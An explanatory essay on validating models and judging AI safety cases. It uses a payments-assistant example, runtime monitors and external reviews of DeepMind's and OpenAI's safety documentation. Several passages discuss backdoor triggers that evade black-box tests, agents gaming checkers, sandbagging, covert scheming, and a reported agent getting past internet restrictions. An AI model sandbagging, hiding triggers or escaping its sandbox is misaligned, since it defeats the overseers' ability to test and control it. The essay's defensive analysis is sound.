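*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) distinguishes two checks on a simulation. Verification compares the program's results with known solutions of the equations it is meant to solve, without reference to the real world. Validation compares the results with experimental data.

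Either can fail without the other. For example, the earlier formula for an aircraft's turn gave a sideways movement of 507 feet in seven seconds.

- **Only verification fails.** The formula describes the aircraft well, but the programmer gives the angle, 21 degrees, to a cosine function that expects radians. The program reports a sideways movement of about 11,800 feet, although the aircraft covers only 2,800 feet in that time. Comparing one result with a calculation by hand exposes the mistake.
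- **Only validation fails.** The program correctly computes 507 feet, but the real aircraft needs two seconds to bank before it starts to turn. After seven seconds it has moved only 260 feet. Nobody could find this error by checking the program against the formula. Somebody has to fly the aircraft and measure.

*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that engineers can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. A flight test can measure how long an aircraft takes to bank, but it is much harder to measure how a warehouse clerk behaves when nobody is watching.

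### Confirmed but never proved

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, make the stronger claim that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true. They were writing about simulations of groundwater and of sites for nuclear waste, such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where officials wanted assurance about the distant future.

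Part of their argument is that natural systems are open, so a model always lacks some of the facts that determine what happens. A groundwater model needs data on how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but engineers can drill holes in only a few places, and they would have to mine out the whole region to know the rock perfectly.

Different models can also fit the same observations. Before geologists accepted that continents move, they knew that Africa and South America had similar fossil animals. Drifting continents explained this, and so did land bridges that had since disappeared. Two errors within one model can cancel out. Suppose the payments company underestimates both how many crates arrive empty and how many of them its monthly stock count catches. Its forecast of the annual loss may be right for years, then become wrong when someone improves the stock count.

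Finally, a successful prediction doesn't prove that the model behind it is correct. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding her at home with the paper doesn't show that it is raining, because she may have stayed home in good weather. Successful predictions can only confirm a model, meaning they make it more probable. Many such predictions, made under varied conditions, confirm it more strongly.

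The results of past forecasts support their caution. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, although such models often match past data well. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had failed to foresee a change in conditions, such as the climate. Five studies from one field cannot give a general failure rate, but they show that a good match with past data is weak evidence that a model will predict accurately when conditions change.

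### Adequate for a stated use

Engineers can accept all this and still use models. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. Validation in this sense is not meant to establish truth, so a model can pass even if it is wrong about causes. An ancient Earth-centred model would qualify for predicting where a planet will appear in the night sky. Oreskes and colleagues, however, cite the same astronomy as a warning, because observations supported it for centuries before astronomers abandoned it.

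The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Rykiel concedes that a comparison with data cannot show that a model's scientific content is true, and thinks only a convention can settle what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues concede that a model can perform well against data, but they raise a harder objection to the phrase "adequate for a given purpose", which is that somebody chooses the purpose and the standard. If a waste site's model only has to satisfy a regulation, its adequacy depends on whether the regulation is adequate. If the model fails, its owners may relax the standard until it passes.

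Rykiel's procedure addresses part of this. He requires modellers to state the purpose, criteria and context before validation begins, and to validate again if the context changes. That works for the payments company, which can check its forecasts every month. It helps little with a waste site that has to stay safe for thousands of years, because nobody can repeat the test in the conditions that matter.

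### A credibility procedure

Several standards set out procedures for judging whether a model is adequate for a given use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has one for simulations of medical devices, called V&V 40, and NASA has NASA-STD-7009. The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles also require evidence that a manufacturer's simulations are credible. These differ in detail but share most of the steps below. The example is the company's assumption that at most one crate in 1,000 is empty when the clerk signs for it.

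1. **State the question.** "Is our picture of the warehouse accurate?" has no answer. "If the assistant pays whenever the clerk has signed, will we pay for more than one empty crate a year?" has one. According to Rykiel, the most common problem with ecological and environmental models is that nobody has stated the criteria for passing.
2. **Grade the stakes.** V&V 40 asks how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. If a monthly stock count would catch most empty crates, and each costs the company at most 5,000 euros, modest evidence is enough. If the assistant buys medicines for a hospital, it isn't.
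3. **Compare the model with new measurements.** Suppose a manager opens 300 crates, chosen at random, just after the clerk has signed for them, and finds three empty. If the true rate were one in 1,000, she would find three or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the assumption has failed. The company can raise its figure to one in 100, but it then needs different crates to test the new figure. Oreskes and colleagues complain that modellers often skip this. They adjust a model to one half of the data, compare it with the other half, adjust it again when the comparison goes badly, and still describe the result as verified. Oberkampf and colleagues use the word *calibration* for adjusting a model to fit measurements, and keep it separate from validation.
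4. **State the range of validity.** The manager opened crates from regular drivers on ordinary weekdays, so her result says nothing about December, when temporary staff work in the warehouse. She can extend the range by repeating the test in December. If the assumption fails there, it can remain valid for the rest of the year.
5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** Three empty crates in 300 are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any rate up to about 2.6 per cent. With 250 crates a year, the company should plan for as many as six or seven empty ones, and not for the 2.5 that its new figure suggests.

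### Thirty million trials

The most favourable result that a tester can get is no failures at all. Suppose that failures occur independently at a rate r. The chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn),

which falls to 5 per cent when rn equals ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Testers express this by saying, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. This is where the earlier figure of 300 clean trials for a rate below 1 per cent comes from.

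The assistant makes 10,000 payments a year, so the table shows how long the company would have to watch it without seeing a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 10,000 payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 years |

The last row is the accuracy the environment model needed for the limit on the yearly risk of harm to be about 0.1 per cent. A plan that allows one failure needs even more trials, about 47 million, because the limit after one failure in n trials is about 4.7/n.

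The trials have to come from real warehouses and banks. A computer can quickly run 30 million payments through the environment model, but that tests the assistant against the model, and the company wants to know whether the model matches the world. Three thousand companies could share the work and finish in a year if they really are similar.

The form of the environment model determines whether counting failures is the right test. If the model lists what can happen and allows those events in any proportion, it is wrong only when something unlisted happens, and people can count such events. If it also gives exact probabilities, it can be wrong even when everything that happens is on the list. For example, empty crates might be listed but arrive ten times as often as the model predicts. Checking the probabilities takes more data than a record with no unlisted events provides.

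### What the calculation leaves out

The figure 3/n assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use, and either assumption can be false.

**Some rare events affect many trials at once.** All 10,000 of the company's payments in a year go through the same bank. If the bank's software has a fault that appears once in ten years, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a year of records will contain no sign of it. When the fault does appear, it may affect hundreds of payments, so for this kind of failure a year of payments counts as one trial rather than 10,000.

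Several of the groundwater models used records too short to show the range of natural conditions. The company's records will have the same problem if it opens a second warehouse, changes its bank or starts buying from abroad.

A rate that the company measured before it installed the assistant may not hold afterward, because people adapt. A delivery driver who learns that the clerk opens only the front crate will put the empty one at the back. The clerk may also open fewer crates once he knows that the gateway checks the paperwork. A thief will deliberately look for cases that the tests missed.

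**A model that behaves differently when people test it.** *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers an AI model that behaves badly when its input has a certain feature, called a *trigger*, which is rarer in tests than in use. This need not involve deception. One example is a self-driving car that was tested almost entirely without snow and whose owner lives where it snows.

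Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ its share in use, and L the extra loss that it causes each time, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester tries m inputs and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava compares two models that are identical except on inputs with the trigger, and proves that for at least one of them the estimate will be wrong, on average, by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

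Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000 but in half of the inputs in use, and that it always causes the maximum loss. With 100 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that the trigger never comes up, in which case the tester sees the same results from a model that never fails and from one that fails half the time in use. The formula gives an average error of at least 11 percentage points. With 3,000 tests, this minimum falls to about 0.6 points.

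If the trigger is effectively a random set of inputs, m questions find it with probability at most mε, however cleverly the tester chooses them. The trigger could also work like a password, with the model behaving badly only when two parts of the input match under a mathematical function with a secret key. Anyone with the key can produce a match every time, but a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one.

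These results concern the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they do not show that ordinary trained models have such triggers. The paper also estimates how many samples a tester who can inspect the model's internals would need. That estimate is unreliable because its proof treats averages over some of the samples as averages over all of them. However, the limits on testing from the outside do not depend on this estimate.

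The trigger problem affects claims based on how the AI model behaved in tests, but not the gateway's daily limit, because the proof of that limit holds for every sequence of requests. A company that cannot run 30 million trials is better off relying on that kind of proof and using its trials to test the few remaining assumptions about the bank and the account.

### A monitor derived from the proof

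Those assumptions may still become false after testing. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that takes the environment model used in a finished proof and generates a program to check whether the assumptions still hold during use.

The proof has the form

A → [α\*]S,

which reads "if A holds at the start, then S holds after any number of repetitions of α". Here α is one cycle of the whole system, including the control program's choice and the movement of the physical world. S is the safety condition, for example that two aircraft are never too close. Where α allows several possibilities, such as different speeds for the other aircraft, the proof covers them all.

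ModelPlex then checks, for each pair of successive observations, whether some run of α could have led from the first to the second. For the two aircraft flying straight at each other, the check works as follows.

1. Let d be the distance at one moment and d⁺ the distance a second later. Our aircraft flies at 400 feet a second and the intruder at some speed v of up to 1,200.
2. The observations fit the environment model if there is a v between 0 and 1,200 for which d⁺ = d − 400 − v.
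3. The intruder's speed is unknown, so the next step removes it from the formula by algebra. Such a v exists exactly when 400 ≤ d − d⁺ ≤ 1,600.

The result is a simple comparison that an onboard computer can make every second. If the distance shrinks by 1,900 feet in a second, the intruder is flying faster than the environment model allows, and the proof no longer applies. A decrease of less than 400 feet also contradicts the model, but an intruder flying away cannot cause a collision, so the engineers can drop the lower limit. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), ModelPlex similarly checks the behaviour that matters to the proof and does not require the exact path. Another condition has to check that the intruder has not turned.

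The same proof yields a check on decisions. The guarantee holds only if the system orders a turn while the aircraft are at least 19,200 feet apart. They can come 1,600 feet closer before the next decision, so the system may continue straight ahead only if they are now at least 20,800 feet apart. If an unverified neural network advises continuing at 20,000 feet, the monitor overrules it and orders the turn. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design that also switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the surroundings as well as the controller.

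Measurement errors complicate the comparison. If each distance reading may be wrong by 50 feet, the difference between two readings may be wrong by 100. A monitor that accepts every pair of readings that could fit the environment model will accept a measured decrease of 1,700 feet, even though the true decrease may be 1,800. A strict monitor that allows at most 1,500 would catch every intruder above the speed limit but would also raise false alarms about some that obey it. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to systems that can only partly observe their surroundings.

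### When detection comes too late

After a mismatch the system has to do something safe, and the best choice is a simple fallback that engineers have proved in advance. For the aircraft it is the turn. The fallback needs time, so a monitor protects anyone only if

time to detect + time for the fallback to work ≤ time until harm.

Suppose the intruder flies at 1,500 feet a second instead of 1,200. The monitor takes up to one second to detect this and the turn takes up to 12 more, so the distance can shrink by as much as 13 × 1,900 = 24,700 feet before the turn is complete. If the intruder was already flying at that speed when it came into view ten nautical miles away, there is ample time. If it speeds up at 19,500 feet, just after the system has ordered the turn, the monitor will detect the change within a second, but the turn is the only remedy and may not finish in time. The fallback also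 needs its own proof for conditions outside the original environment model, since it will operate exactly when an assumption has failed.

Some harm is complete as soon as the action takes place. The payments company's daily check of its bank statement finds a theft only after the money has gone, whereas holding a payment for a few days delays the harm. A person who learns of an irreversible payment after the fact has no control over it and has received only what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of AI agents, calls a notification.

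A monitor also depends on what it can observe. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a robot whose controller and safety check use the same camera. When a pallet blocks the view, the check confirms the controller's mistake. Extra sensors would help, as would a rule that the robot slows down whenever something blocks its view. A monitor that relies on the warehouse clerk's signature also can't directly observe what it is meant to check.

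### Checking what a software agent has changed

For software, people can often check the result directly instead of relying on a model of how the agent's actions lead to it. Zhu and Cai describe tests that do this, such as τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. The test compares the final state of the database, rather than the agent's own account of what it did, with what the task and the company's rules require.

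The payments company could apply the same idea. Before the assistant pays an invoice, a separate program records the state of the accounts and the supplier records. Afterwards it reads them again, with its own login to the bank, and checks two things:

- The intended change took place, so exactly one payment of the right amount went to the right account.
- Nothing else changed, so no other payment left and no supplier's details are different.

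People easily forget the second check, and without it an assistant that pays the invoice and also edits an account number would pass.

One success is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. An assistant that handles 99 per cent of payments correctly gets through a day of 40 payments without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time.

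Zhu and Cai warn that an agent may also defeat the check, either by satisfying the visible web page while changing the wrong account or by altering what the checker inspects. They recommend fixing the objective, the identity of the environment and the source of each measurement before the agent starts. They also advise against using the agent as the only judge of its work, because the judge would share the agent's errors. For the company, this means the assistant must not be able to write to the records that the checking program reads.

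Final states are easiest to check where software keeps exact records and a tester can reset everything and try again. But a check of final states would miss a leak if an agent copied the customer list to a stranger without changing any of the company's records. Preventing that leak requires the flow rules described earlier. Tests on copies of websites also leave out the people whom real actions affect, such as a traveller who may already be at the airport when an agent cancels their booking.

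### Environment models that learn from data

Developers increasingly train neural networks, often on video, to simulate an environment. Engineers then have to validate an environment model whose assumptions nobody wrote down.

Such a simulation can look convincing and still fail to keep the world consistent. According to Zhu and Cai, the preview of Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through, had a visual memory of about one minute. If a forklift in such a scene drives behind a shelf and stays there for two minutes, nothing ensures that it will still be there afterwards, so a robot that performs safely in the simulation may have learned that hidden forklifts disappear. Zhu and Cai suggest testing separately whether the picture is continuous, whether places stay consistent from every viewpoint, whether objects keep their identity when out of sight, and whether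 the scene still changes by the same rules when somebody intervenes. Watching the video mainly tests the first. They also recommend testing the agent and the simulation together, because the agent may learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

Accurate prediction may not be enough either. Zou (2026, University of York) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a network can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing what would happen if visibility changed. The same could happen at the payments company. The clerk calls the supplier when an invoice looks wrong, so in the company's records, the invoices he called about are false more often than others. A network trained on these records would correctly predict more fraud after a call. An assistant that used it to plan might try to reduce fraud by discouraging calls, which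 would remove one of the company's best defences. Correcting this would require data from interventions, such as calling about randomly chosen invoices, or a causal model that people can inspect.

Zou concludes that safety arguments need environment models with explicit assumptions, causes and operating limits, and announces an approach called Structural Causal World Models. Stanford Law School asks developers to compare a simulation with data from the real setting, including rare but serious events, and to validate again after every material change. Both requirements are sensible, but neither source reports a measurement of how far a learned environment model differs from the real world.

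Until somebody can measure that, Zhu and Cai recommend moving in stages. Developers first test the agent in a simulation they can fully inspect, then add noise, delays and other agents, and then connect the agent being tested to a small part of the real setting within fixed limits. A warehouse robot would start at walking pace in an empty aisle, with an emergency stop that does not depend on the network, and engineers would record each time the real forklifts did something the simulation had not allowed.

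## Judging a published safety claim

The payments company can open crates to check its own assumptions, but an outsider who wants to know whether an AI system is safe usually has only what the developer has published, which is sometimes a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a given context.

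*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the gateway never orders payments of more than 20,000 euros in a banking day". Evidence is facts that people can check, such as test results or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the gateway, it has to show that the program on the company's computer is the one the proof covers.

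### How a safety case goes out of date

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power build a system to a precise specification, look for its hazards and show that the design deals with them. The safety case changes little until somebody changes the design. Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems undermine this practice. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Its behaviour can change with *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of examples) or with *scaffolding* (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions). A company that builds on a supplier's model may not control when the supplier updates it.

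Suppose the payments assistant made no errors on 3,000 test invoices, and its supplier then replaces the model. The company's evidence is now about a model it no longer uses. Adding a tool can break the company's safety argument even if the model stays the same and the evidence still holds. Suppose a technician gives the assistant a tool for editing supplier records. The test results still describe how well it reads invoices, but the company had argued that a fraudulent e-mail could change an account number only if the records clerk made the change, and that is no longer true.

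The company can ask its supplier to keep one version of the model available, and it can repeat the tests after every update. It can also base its most important claims on parts that change rarely, such as the gateway, whose proof still holds after every model update. Lee and colleagues suggest linking claims to live measurements, so that the safety case changes with the system.

They also point out that evaluators often have no agreed standard of correctness and can only argue that a system is no worse than what people used before. For example, the claim that an assistant makes no more mistakes than the previous bookkeeper is informative only if somebody counted the bookkeeper's mistakes.

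### Five questions

1. **What is the claim about?** It may concern the model alone, the model with its tools and safeguards, or a *deployment*, meaning a particular use by particular people. Tests on the model alone do not cover a product that adds memory and internet access.
2. **Which environment does it assume?** The document should identify the users, the connected systems and the people who supervise. If it identifies none of them, the claim should be an output property. Otherwise something is missing.
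3. **Which steps did somebody prove, which did somebody test, and which does the author merely assert?** A proof covers every case within its assumptions (for OSS-Verify, every input under 64 megabytes), and a test only cases like the ones tried. Suppose a claim needs two premises, a tested one with a 1 per cent chance of being false and an asserted one with a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one is false may be as high as 21 per cent, and more testing of the first would hardly reduce it.
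4. **Who could make an assumption false?** It might be a thief, a hurried employee, a supplier, the developer or the AI system itself. An assumption that somebody has a reason to attack needs more protection than one that can fail only by accident.
5. **What change ends the claim's validity?** Examples are a new version, a new tool, a new group of users or a date.

### DeepMind's claim about scheming

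In 2025 Google DeepMind claimed that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Let H mean that the model can cause such harm, T that it is as stealthy as the most capable humans, and A that it has basic *situational awareness*, roughly a knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The argument was:

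- H → (T and A)
- not (T and A)
- therefore, not H

This avoids the harder problem of showing that the model's aims are good. The inference is valid, so any doubt must be about the premises or what the terms mean.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports what six reviewers found in about four person-months of work. They had trouble establishing what H meant. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The missing system description also left the term "AI model" ambiguous.

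The environment was equally unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what supervision. The phrase might even cover all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that summarises papers for a few researchers can do much less damage than the same model editing Android's code. The reviewers recommended that anyone assessing a safety case obtain models of both the system and its environment, such as the control structure that STPA analysts draw.

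DeepMind's premise was that severe harm requires both abilities. It reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI system under similar supervision would need similar skill. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the analogy, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling. They offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over 460 million dollars.

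Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded it, with estimated losses of two billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, so the accidents do not show how much stealth a saboteur needs. But they show that one change that passes ordinary checks can cause losses this large, and a saboteur who needs to fool the checkers only once may need less skill than DeepMind assumed.

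One premise of DeepMind's safety claim was that the model lacked at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for both. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. DeepMind also had not shown that the model wasn't *sandbagging*, or performing badly on purpose.

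If sandbagging is possible, the system under test could make an assumption false. Its supervisors could also do so unintentionally, by trusting it too much or by falling behind, since it may produce more work than they can review. The reviewers also describe a slower route, in which one model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness.

In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, other models developed before the next regular test will too. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the tested abilities, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. They want the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

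The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in its decision to release the model or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision and found the gaps serious, though many would be unremarkable in an exploratory paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. They recommend that a developer that must keep some evidence secret state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

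### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Days later, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

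OpenAI's guidelines cover the training run, including the model, its *sandbox* (a closed computing environment) and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover use inside the company or by customers. A safety case that followed them would therefore not support a claim about a released product. OpenAI wants developers to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages, to find gaps before a model does.

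**Proof, test and assertion.** In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts are tests, and a failed one is good evidence that the method doesn't work, but a stronger model may find another.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how a safety case is challenged. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Developers must also track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adapt to it, which addresses part of the sandbagging objection to DeepMind's case.

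The guidelines are more definite than DeepMind's case about what ends a safety case's validity. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan to pause all affected runs. The second rule protects people only if somebody finds the flaw before a model uses it.

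The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for judging assumptions, because even a harmless blocked attempt is evidence about the model.

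By November, OpenAI had engaged four outside assessors and reported that it had introduced safety cases. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will spend four months on four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims differ in subject and in what would make them out of date.

| Claim | What it is about | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training process | More training |
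| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Models under test conditions | A new model or a better test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | The record of a deployment | Each further day of use |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Models together with their monitors | Training that changes how a model reasons |

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If the monitors cannot detect subversion, a record with no detected attempts is weak evidence that none took place.

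### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also distinguishes models from systems. According to Recital 97, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own, because they need further components such as a user interface. The definition of an AI system in Article 3, as published by the European Commission, refers to outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

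Companies that supply general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Article 53 requires them to document a model for the authorities and to give information to companies that build it into their own systems. The payments company could use that information as evidence in its own safety case.

The duties on a system depend mostly on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. Using a language model to pay a company's own invoices does not appear to be among the high-risk uses in Annex III, but using the same model to choose among job applicants is. The duties on Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December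 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

The legal division differs from the one between output and consequence properties. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm. Such harm depends on the environment. The law gives suppliers this duty because they can change the model, which is O'Keefe's sense of a "model property".

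CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out that intended purpose is also an awkward test for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. The law also doesn't settle when a safety claim expires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't always create a new one. A company could therefore fine-tune its assistant without legally creating a new model and still have to repeat all its tests.

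### The payments assistant, worded badly and well

Suppose the payments company tells its auditors:

> We have mathematically proved that our AI payments assistant is safe, and it made no mistakes in testing.

The company proved something about the gateway, not about the assistant. "Safe" could mean any of the managers' six requirements or none of them, and the auditors cannot tell how many tests there were, or on what kind of invoice. The company could write this instead:

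> Our payments gateway never orders the bank to pay out more than 20,000 euros in a banking day, and it sends money only to the account numbers on file for our 40 approved payees. We have proved this for every sequence of requests, including requests from an AI assistant that a thief controls. To conclude that no more than 20,000 euros a day can reach a thief, we also assume that nobody can pay from the account except through the gateway, that the bank carries out each order once, on the day the gateway counts it towards, that the gateway's clock is right, and that our computer runs the program as written. An employee with the bank password could bypass the gateway, and our daily check of the bank statement against the gateway's orders would reveal this only after the money had gone. We have not proved that the account numbers on file are correct or that we owe the money. If a fraudster tricks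 our records clerk into entering a false number, he could receive up to 20,000 euros a day until we notice. In March our assistant read 3,000 invoices, chosen at random from last year's, and named the right payee every time. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on invoices like those is below 1 in 1,000. We did not test invoices written to deceive it. This statement expires on 31 December, or earlier if we change the gateway's program, the bank, or who can pay from the account. If our supplier updates the language model, the limits proved for the gateway still hold, but we will have to repeat the March test.
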